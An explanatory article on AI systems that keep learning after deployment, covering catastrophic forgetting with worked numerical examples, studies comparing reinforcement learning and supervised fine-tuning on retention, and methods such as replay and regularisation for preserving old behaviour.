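# Catastrophic forgetting and adversarial manipulation in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

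## Systems that keep learning after deployment

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers from data. Developers usually train a model, test it and release it, then leave its parameters unchanged until the next release. A model whose parameters are fixed in this way is called frozen.

Some systems keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, using data that arrive while people use them. This is called online learning. Continual learning is the related idea of learning from a sequence of tasks, or from changing data, while trying to keep earlier abilities. A system can learn online without any mechanism for keeping its earlier abilities.

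A system that keeps learning after deployment faces two dangers. Later updates can erase an ability it had when its developer tested it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Anyone who can influence the incoming data can also influence what the system learns. Tests before release reveal little about either danger in a system that inspects train wheels or screens files for malware.

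### One turn of the update cycle

A simple example is a model that predicts a cutting tool's wear, in millimetres, by multiplying the hours the tool has run by a single parameter, θ. In this example, θ is currently 0.10.

A tool comes off the machine after 2 hours, and a technician measures 0.30 mm of wear. The model had predicted 0.20 mm. The system then computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01.

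Next comes the gradient, the slope of the loss as θ changes. For this measurement it is 2 × (0.20 − 0.30) × 2 = −0.4. The minus sign means that raising θ would lower the loss. A gradient step moves the parameter a little way in that direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, θ goes from 0.10 to 0.12, and the prediction for the same tool rises to 0.24, which is closer to the truth.

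A neural network has thousands or billions of parameters, and the gradient holds one slope for each. The backpropagation algorithm computes all these slopes by working backwards from the loss. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, found that every continual-learning design it covered used backpropagation except one, which averages the features of new examples to form a representative for each new class.

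The same step also raised the prediction for a tool with 5 hours of use from 0.50 to 0.60, although nobody had measured a 5-hour tool. This happened because every prediction uses the same parameter. Sharing parameters lets a model generalise to cases outside its data, but it also means that an update on one kind of data can alter behaviour on another.

The changed model's predictions then affect its own future training data. Because the model now predicts more wear, the factory replaces its tools sooner. Fewer tools reach 5 hours, so the factory collects fewer of the measurements that would show whether 0.60 was right.

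*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this feedback loop. In the passive form, the surroundings react to the system's output, as the factory does here. In the active form, the system picks its own next input, for instance by choosing which software tool to call. Social media feeds are an example of the passive form. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, cites them as a rough existing example of AI that learns continuously.

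### What can change after release

When a chatbot recalls a name from last week, its parameters usually have not changed, although people often say it has "learned" the name. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels according to where the adaptation occurs.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | Every query stands alone |
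| In-context | The text in the context window, which is all the material a language model can take into account at once | Until the session ends | A chatbot follows a correction from earlier in the same chat |
| Storage-based | An external store of notes or documents | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; retrieval from a document collection |
| Parameter-based | The parameters themselves | Across sessions | A coding assistant's weights shift when users reject its suggestions |

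They also express the difference mathematically. A system's answer to an input x is drawn from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state (past inputs, stored notes and weights). In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. At the other three levels, z depends on that system's history.

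Their use of "frozen" is stricter than the common one. Here, as in ordinary usage, a model is frozen if its parameters stay fixed between releases, even if the product around it keeps notes. Likewise, "forgetting" and "poisoning" here refer to problems at the parameter-based level.

The restriction has a practical reason. Fazl Barez points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2026) that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

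A system can learn at more than one level at once. For parameter-based learning, an operator can keep a separate learner for each user or pool everyone's data into one shared model. Pooling gives the learner far more data, but it also passes whatever the model learns from one user on to all the others.

### How often the parameters move

At one extreme, a system takes a gradient step after every example. It reacts quickly to new data, but a single faulty reading also changes its weights immediately. Developers can't test each version thoroughly because the next update replaces it almost at once.

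Other systems collect data and update in batches, perhaps every few hours. *Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning* (2026) describes such a system for forecasting in industrial settings where the data are too large to store. The system makes one training pass over the newest batch and keeps a small buffer of examples. Anything removed from the buffer is permanently lost. Training on a batch averages out some of the noise in single readings. The pause between batches also leaves time for an update gate, a set of tests that the new parameters must pass before they replace the old ones.

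Updating a model through occasional new releases is even slower. The developer gathers feedback for weeks or months, trains a new version, evaluates it and replaces the old one. The model does not learn while people are using it.

Batch updates and releases are not sharply distinct, since a system updated every six hours is a frozen model between updates. The distinction matters less than how much checking can be done between updates and how directly the training data come from the system's use.

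*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the retraining schedule as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of an ageing model's mistakes, and proposes using forecasts of the model's performance to decide when to retrain. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) compared periodic retraining with reusing previously trained models where they still fit, and found that periodic retraining took on average 8.7 times more time and cost for comparable performance.

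### Why operators want updates

The main reason to let a system keep learning after deployment is distribution shift, a change from the data it learned from to the data it meets in use. The inputs may change, as when a factory starts making a new product. The inputs may also look the same but mean something different. For example, after a supplier switches alloys, the vibration that used to indicate a worn tool may no longer indicate wear. In both cases, a model that has stopped learning still applies the relation it learned from the old data.

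Barez gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January. It has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026) tested continual adaptation on delivery delays in four supply-chain domains, where operating conditions and relations between firms keep changing. It also lists settings where feedback is late or scarce. This is a problem for any learner, because the ordinary loss in the cycle above can't be computed without the true outcome.

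Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast when a machine will need attention, so that mechanics can service it before it fails and leave healthy machines alone. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses real maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations keep entering production while old ones keep running, so the model has to learn the new ones without getting worse on the old ones. Storing all the data and retraining from scratch each time isn't feasible in many high-volume plants, because industrial machines generate too much data.

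Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, a family of methods for finding solutions that hold up when conditions turn out worse than expected. The baselines included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), methods for adapting a model from one setting to another, online learning methods, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better than these baselines and reduced maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% lower.

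Online learning was one of the methods that did worse in that comparison. Updating on new data was evidently not enough, and the more successful methods probably benefited from also protecting performance on older configurations. The figure for the saving comes from experiments on maintenance data, though. In a running plant, mechanics would act on the predictions and so change the next batch of data, which could make the saving larger or smaller.

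In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined whether old models need to change at all. They studied visual inspection, where a detector learns the normal appearance of a product and flags departures from it. They built one detector per product category, left it unchanged, and had the system select a detector for each unlabelled test image. Further learning improved on this baseline in some settings, and a shared model using real historical images could beat the separate detectors. In other settings, the early gains disappeared during later tasks. Separate models performed worse at Bosch, so whether old models need to change seems to depend on the task and on how reliably a system can tell which model an input needs.

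Malware detectors also need quick updates. Forrester (2021), in *'Catastrophic forgetting'*, reported on work at the security company Sophos, where retraining the whole network took about a week and fine-tuning took about an hour. A week is a long time to leave customers without protection against new malware. But old malware still circulates, and a detector fine-tuned only on the newest samples may let it through. Malware also changes partly in response to detectors, because its writers have an incentive to alter whatever the detectors catch.

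In both cases, the learner needs stability, the ability to keep old learning, and plasticity, the ability to take in new learning. These trade off because they depend on the same parameters. The learning rate is the crudest control over the balance. In the tool-wear example, η = 0.125 would have moved θ to 0.15, matching the latest measurement exactly, including any error the technician made. With η = 0.005, θ would have moved only to 0.102, and the model would have needed many measurements to register a real change in the tools. At the limit, a frozen model has a learning rate of zero, which makes it fully stable but leaves it no plasticity.

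### How things stand in late 2026

Learning after deployment is most developed in narrow systems. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline that adapts to changing factory sensor data while replaying selected old data, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature in commercial machine-vision software. Researchers are also developing continual learning for safety equipment, such as the trackside detection of faulty train wheels in *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026). Avoiding deep networks prevents catastrophic forgetting only in some designs. The wheel-fault paper says some existing methods escape it this way, but the one-parameter wear model, which is not a deep network, would still fit ordinary tools less well after a long run of unusual ones.

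Large language models mostly do not change between releases. Transformer explains that telling a chatbot it did well does not alter its weights, and Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable ("frontier") models. He added that outsiders get little information about how often developers update them. Some products are exceptions. The code editor Cursor, for example, has retrained models on its users' reactions and shipped new versions several times a day.

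Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Google researchers had by then published two designs aimed at this problem. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights while the system runs. Nested Learning splits a network into fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that hold steady, to try to get plasticity and stability from different parts of one model. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

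Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that the problem needs solving. He expects larger systems with longer contexts to become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do. If he is right, developers of language models could keep the weights fixed and avoid much of the risk.

In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that changing a system's weights after deployment was still being researched, but they already wanted evaluators to track how a system's behaviour changes over time instead of testing it at a single point. Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to describe any frontier model that continuously updates its own weights while in use.

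## What catastrophic forgetting is and why updates cause it

Forgetting begins with the side effect seen in the tool-wear model, where a step that corrected one prediction also changed another. The effect can be trivial or can ruin the model, so it helps to measure it.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a model learns several tasks one after another, and after each task its developer tests it again on all the earlier ones. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of an old task as the model's best earlier accuracy on it minus its accuracy now. Let a(l, j) stand for the accuracy on task j after training on task l. Once the model has trained on task k, its forgetting of task j is

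f(j) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j)

where the maximum runs over all the stages before k. The overall score, F, is the average of f(j) over the k − 1 old tasks.

In their example, a model's accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 straight after learning it, 0.8 after task 2, 0.6 after task 3 and 0.5 after task 4. Its forgetting of task 1 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure subtracts from the accuracy straight after learning, which gives only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 because it ignores the improvement from task 2. A negative f(j) means that later training improved accuracy on the old task.

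Averages can hide a serious loss. If the same model had also forgotten 0.2 of task 2 and 0.1 of task 3, F would be 0.2, the same as for a model that had forgotten 0.6 of one task and nothing of the other two. The difference would matter a great deal to a train wheel inspector if each task were detecting a different kind of crack.

The score also depends on which question the tester asks. Take a network that learns handwritten digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. The tester can show it a 1 and ask whether it is a 0 or a 1, or ask which of the ten digits it is. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the ten-way question, which is much harder, because a model in use is rarely told which task an input belongs to. With the ten-way question, though, a difference in accuracy does not separate forgetting from confusion, according to *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization*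 (2019).

In the digit example, a network later trained on 7s may mistake some 1s for 7s, even though it still separates 0s from 1s as well as before. When forgetting is measured by the difference in accuracy, these errors count as forgetting.

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as an update that makes a learner's predictions about all future data inconsistent with its earlier ones. They leave accuracy out of the definition because, they argue, a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate change in its score, and can revise its predictions for good reasons without losing anything. They prove that exact Bayesian updating, in which a learner reweights every hypothesis by how well it explains the data, does not forget. Ordinary neural networks don't update this way, and they forget even when the data keep coming from one unchanging source.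 Most of the evidence below still uses some version of the accuracy measure, because an operator can compute it with only a stored test set.

### Other losses that look similar

Distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy without any forgetting, since it affects even a frozen model. A developer can tell the two apart by running the old and new versions of a model on the same test data from before the update. If the new version does worse, it has forgotten something.

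Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things. Chaudhry and colleagues measure a related problem, which they call intransigence. They take the accuracy of a reference model with access to all the data on the newest task and subtract the accuracy of the model that learned in sequence. If the reference model reaches 0.90 and the sequential one 0.75, intransigence is 0.15. A strong penalty against changing the weights can cause intransigence in a network that has not lost plasticity, so a high score does not prove that plasticity has declined.

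Unlearning is the deliberate removal of something, such as a person's private data, from a trained model. The change in the weights may look the same as in catastrophic forgetting, but the developer intends it. Attackers can also cause forgetting on purpose.

Forgetting can also be spurious, meaning that the ability survives in the weights but the usual input no longer triggers it. For example, a language model fine-tuned on arithmetic puzzles might answer an ordinary question as if it were a puzzle. Researchers look for surviving abilities by rewording the prompt, or by retraining the model briefly and seeing how quickly the ability returns. The retraining test is almost as old as the study of catastrophic forgetting.

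### The addition experiment of 1989

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits two papers with bringing the problem to researchers' attention, one by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989 and one by Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network to add. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 5 and 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two, and kept testing it on the sums that contain a one.

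Within five rounds of training on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15. Earlier experiments with word pairs had found that people also forget old material when they learn new material, but gradually.

In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network and described it in more detail. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and the digits 1 and 2 shared two of these units. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were therefore nearly identical, but the correct outputs differed. According to French, catastrophic forgetting is most likely when similar inputs have quite different outputs.

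The rebuilt network forgot about as fast as the original. Hetherington and Seidenberg used 16 sums in each set, so that no sum appeared in both, and averaged the results over five runs. The number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five passes.

But they doubted that the knowledge had gone. After 40 passes through the twos, their network got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones and threes together, and after three passes it got 86.3% of the ones right. Some of this quick recovery must have come from a general readiness to learn sums, because over the first five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, which it had never seen before. Over 25 passes, though, it did better on the ones than on the threes, and the difference was statistically clear, so it had also kept something specific to the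 ones.

According to French, later work found that not all catastrophic forgetting is shallow in this way. Even when an ability can be recovered, it is no use to anyone relying on the network's answers until somebody notices the loss and retrains the network.

The same network learned both sets of sums without trouble when it trained on them in mixed order. It had enough capacity for both sets, so learning them one after the other must have caused the forgetting.

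### Forgetting with two weights

A model with only two weights can show how updates cause forgetting. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is a single example with input (1, 1) and target 1. Task B is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 0. The loss is half the squared error, which simplifies the derivatives.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for A (target 1) | Prediction for B (target 0) | Loss on A | Loss on B |
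|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the start | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (0, 0.5), after training on B alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of the loss is the error times the input. For B, that is w₁ × (1, 0), so each step shrinks w₁ and does not change w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405, and eventually to zero. Training stops at (0, 0.5), where A's prediction has fallen to 0.5. The total loss over both tasks is 0.125 both before and after training, so training has only moved the error from B to A.

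The model has enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights (0, 1) fit both exactly. But training on B's data alone produces no error that would raise w₂, and A's data are no longer included. If the model trains on both examples together, B's error lowers w₁ at the first step, which slightly lowers A's prediction. From the second step, A's error raises w₂, and the weights converge to (0, 1).

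It may seem odd that A suffers at all. At the start A's error is zero, so its gradient is zero too, and a developer who looked only at gradients would expect a small update to do A no harm. The harm comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weights move. For a change in the weights Δ, the change in A's loss is

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is A's gradient at the start and H, the Hessian, is the table of A's curvatures. For most models this is an approximation, but here it is exact. The first term is zero. H has a 1 in all four places, so ΔᵀHΔ works out as (Δ₁ + Δ₂)². Training on B changed the weights by Δ = (−0.5, 0), which gives 0.25, and half of that is 0.125, precisely A's new loss.

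The loss on A grows with the square of the distance w₁ moves, so it is easy to miss early on. The first step on B moves w₁ by 0.05 and raises the loss on A by only 0.00125, but moving w₁ ten times as far raises it a hundred times as much. An operator who compares each version of an online learner only with the previous one could see a long run of small increases and approve them all.

The direction of a weight change matters as much as its size. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) changes the weights by (−0.5, +0.5). The two changes cancel, so A's prediction stays the same, even though this move is longer (0.71 against 0.5) than the one that damaged it. A flat direction like this exists whenever more than one set of weights fits the old task. Large networks have many flat directions, but training on the new data won't necessarily follow them.

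Real networks can also be much less smooth than this example. French writes of "weight cliffs", places where moving the weights slightly disrupts a lot of earlier learning. He cites a study in which Kolen and Pollack tried 40,000 combinations of starting weights on a tiny network and found that very small differences could change the training time enormously. This evidence is indirect because the study measured training time rather than forgetting, but it suggests that the curvature formula is reliable only for small updates.

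### Which tasks interfere

How much training on B damages the prediction for A depends on what the two examples have in common. If B were the same example as A, training on it would do no damage. If B's input were (1, −1), every step would raise one weight by as much as it lowered the other, so A's prediction would stay at 1 whatever B's target was. The damage comes from inputs like (1, 0), which partly overlap with A's.

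Ramasesh and colleagues (2021) also found that forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) cites that result alongside others that differ. In one mathematical model of wide networks, forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. In some linear models, a greater distance between the tasks' best weights need not increase forgetting. These results probably disagree partly because "similar" can refer to the inputs, the features a network uses, or the weights that solve each task.

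Cao and colleagues use the weights. They study a learner that sees each example once, with no stored data, and they measure forgetting as the squared distance from the current weights to an old task's best weights, compared with that distance just after the old task. They then derive upper limits on the expected forgetting. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that each task has one best set of weights, the limit depends on

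q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ

where γ is the learning rate, μ is the least curvature and n is the number of examples per task. With γμ = 0.01, q drops below 1 once each task has 138 examples. From then on, the gap between an old task and a later one counts for less with every further task that follows. At 200 examples q is about 0.54. The gap to the latest task then has a weight of about 2.5, the gap to the one before it 1.4, and the gap to the one before that 0.7. The most recent task does most to determine how far the learner ends up from its old solutions.

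In this regime, their limit favours spacing similar tasks apart, and otherwise it favours putting them together. More data per task improves one part of the limit but worsens another, because noise from individual examples builds up over a longer pass. In their experiments with neural networks on standard image tests, less data per task was associated with higher accuracy and less forgetting of old tasks.

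These results limit how bad forgetting can get but don't predict how bad it will be. For example, they can't reproduce the peak at intermediate similarity, because a larger gap never lowers the limit. The advice on ordering is also hard to use after deployment, when developers don't control which data come next.

Forgetting is not inevitable, even with plain gradient descent. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions under which it becomes arbitrarily small without special protection. French describes earlier work by McRae and Hetherington that found something similar in practice. They first trained a network on random samples from a domain with a lot of regular structure. When the network then learned new examples, catastrophic interference disappeared, apparently because the examples resembled what it already knew.

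Large language models have had far more of this preparatory training than any network of the 1990s, so one might hope that it would protect them from forgetting.

### The KL law

It protects them only partly, and how much they forget depends heavily on how they learn the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, such as a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), as they used it, the model writes its own answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced.

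They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure how well the models kept their old abilities, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities depends on each method's settings, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

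RL improved performance on the new task while hardly changing scores on the old ones. Supervised training also improved performance on the new task, but it substantially lowered the old scores, most of all in mathematics. Supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions, so increasing model size did not help.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss under either method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on inputs from the new task. For two probability distributions p and q over possible answers, it is

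KL(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

with the sum running over all the answers. It is zero when p and q are identical, and grows as q gives low probability to answers that p considered likely. In their law, p comes from the original model and q from the fine-tuned one.

To test the idea in hundreds of runs, they built a toy problem from handwritten digits. The network classifies a digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same kind, so for a 4 it can output 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Suppose the original network gives each of these a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned network that still does so has a KL of zero. One that now gives 0 a probability of 0.96, and each of the others 0.01, has a KL of about 2.1. Both fine-tuned networks always classify the 4 correctly, even though the second one's probabilities are far from the original's.

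The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost. A curve based on KL fitted the results with an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised and RL runs fell on the same curve. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and they attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

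| Predictor in the toy problem | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the original model to the new one | 0.96 |
| KL in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, plain sum | 0.34 |

The plain weight change predicted forgetting poorly, which agrees with the two-weight example, where the longer move did no harm. It is more surprising that the scaled version did not track forgetting closely either. Chaudhry and colleagues show that for small updates KL is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. This is the curvature formula with F in place of H, so a weight change scaled in this way should track forgetting closely.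 Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

### Does the algorithm matter, or what it learns?

To test whether KL was only a by-product of some other advantage of RL, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the toy problem would keep the network closest to its original outputs, then used them for ordinary supervised training. This "oracle" version forgot less than RL did. They also trained a network by supervised learning on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched RL's trade-off. So supervised training can preserve old abilities very well when it uses well-chosen answers, and what the model learns to output matters more than the training algorithm.

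RL tends to find such answers because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are correct. Keeping the correct answers and discarding the other gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, in the same proportion as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution over correct answers is closer to the original, measured by KL from the new distribution to the old. A supervised dataset might instead contain only the least likely answer, and train the model to give only that answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL ends up at the closest solution, but this proof needs assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. It also concerns the reverse KL, which was a close second in the table.

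RL also differs from supervised training in that it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues had credited RL's advantage to the way it weights good and bad answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested an on-policy method that ignores wrong answers and a method that uses wrong answers from another model. The on-policy method caused about as little forgetting as full RL, while the other method behaved like supervised training.

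Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with different models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, general knowledge, or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on and on mathematics and safety. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

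| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / drop | RL: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

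Supervised training improved instruction following more than RL did, but it could have extreme side effects. On a test of open-ended chat, the Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4. Its win rate fell to 0% after supervised training on the arithmetic puzzle, compared with 42% after RL on the same puzzle.

A score of zero could mean that the model lost its ability to chat or that it just stopped using it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that language models seemed to have forgotten. However, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs internally, on a scale where 1 means no change. The RL model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, so supervised training had evidently changed more than the format of the answers.

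Chen and colleagues also varied how recently the model had written the answers it trained on. Training on correct answers written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting, which is useful because generating answers at every step takes a lot of compute.

The results with stale answers are hard to explain if the learned distribution alone determines how much a model forgets. By the proof above, a model's own correct answers form the correct distribution closest to the starting model. Yet training on them moved the models a long way, measured by either KL or forgetting. Repeated training on only a handful of sampled answers per question can probably move a model well away from the distribution those samples came from. Developers who pick harmless-looking data therefore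 still have to check how training changed the model.

### Where KL fails as a predictor

KL on the new task can't fully explain forgetting. In the two-weight example, the weights (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) give identical predictions for task B. Any measure based only on predictions for B's inputs therefore puts them equally far from the start, even though one has forgotten half of A and the other has forgotten nothing. The KL law is an empirical pattern in how large networks change under common training methods, and it could fail when the methods or the data are unusual.

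Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting in their own experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. Squaring that gives about 0.27, well below the 0.71 for Shenfeld's language models. The comparison is rough because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line. RL had a smaller KL and a smaller loss than supervised training in every case they list. Between kinds of supervised training, however, more KL did not always mean more forgetting. A small Llama model trained on another model's answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. When trained on its own stale answers, it had a lower KL of 39.3 but lost 34.6 points.

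The amount of forgetting at a given KL also varies by task. A small Qwen model reached a KL of 34.9 after RL on the arithmetic puzzle and lost 0.9 points. When the same model trained on its own stale answers to general-knowledge questions, it reached a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. An operator therefore could not apply one task's safe KL limit to another. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

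In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for a better explanation inside a model. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, in the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues used. By switching heads between inputs and observing the answers, they identified a circuit of 297 heads that the original model relied on for chemistry questions. About 52% of those heads remained in the circuit after supervised training, compared with about 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, even though it had a larger KL from the original.

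That appears to contradict the KL law, but the test differed in several ways. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns the new one. They started RL from the supervised model, which had already moved away from the original. They report no KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown. They identified the circuit from chemistry questions, the new task, so its link to the old abilities is indirect. The study also covers only one model, so it is a stronger reason to look at internal structure than to reject the law.

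On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from anything the learner already produced, and RL began to cause forgetting too. They also found that supervised-style updates caused slightly less forgetting than RL when the learner could represent only one cluster of answers and had to move the whole cluster to reach the new answers. A small stream learner may be closer to that case than a language model is.

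Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack an account of why a larger KL divergence on a new task should disrupt old knowledge, and they did not test frontier-scale models. They also did not study learners that train continually on data other than their own current outputs, which is how many deployed systems learn. The wear model, for example, learns from a technician's measurements, however far they are from its own predictions. Training a coding assistant on its own recent suggestions that users accepted would be close to on-policy, but training it on the code users wrote in place of its suggestions would be supervised learning from outside answers, which carries a greater risk of forgetting.

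## Methods for keeping old behaviour, and how well they keep safety training

When developers have to train a model on answers from outside the model, the easiest way to limit forgetting is to choose gentler training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several comparisons in which supervised fine-tuning had caused far more forgetting than on-policy training, this time varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples each step averages over). When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to use software tools, the settings that scored best on the new task caused severe forgetting. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities.

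They also reran the case where supervised training had forgotten the most in Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With different settings, supervised training matched RL's gain and forgot almost nothing, so at least part of the gap between the methods came from the settings. This is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, because they had already compared each method at its best settings.

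Gentle settings don't always prevent forgetting. On questions from the US bar exam, the best supervised run gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of old ability. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the training run itself, such as the size of the weight change, and found none, so a developer has to test the old abilities directly. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as using all nine of their tests. An online learner is harder to tune, because settings that suited last month's data may not suit next month's.

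Five kinds of method go further and use some record of the old behaviour when updating the weights. The table compares them on the two-weight example, where training on task B alone moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and spoiled task A, although (0, 1) fits both tasks. It lists the weights each method ends with when the old behaviour counts as much as B's loss.

| Method | Final weights | Error on A | Error on B | What the developer must keep |
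|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Replay of A | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Old examples, or a model that can generate them |
| EWC, diagonal penalty | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Old weights and one importance value for each |
| EWC, full curvature | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Old weights and a value for every pair of weights |
| Gradient projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | The protected directions |
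| Distillation on A's input | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Old inputs and the earlier model |
| Distillation on B's input | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | The earlier model |
| Separate parameters | (0.5, 0.5) for A, (0, 0.5) for B | 0 | 0 | Weights for each task and a way to choose between them |

### Replay

The developer stores examples of earlier tasks, or generates them, and mixes them into the new training data. The model then minimises

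L = L(new) + λ × L(old)

where λ sets how much the old examples count. In the two-weight example, replaying A amounts to training on both tasks together, which reaches (0, 1).

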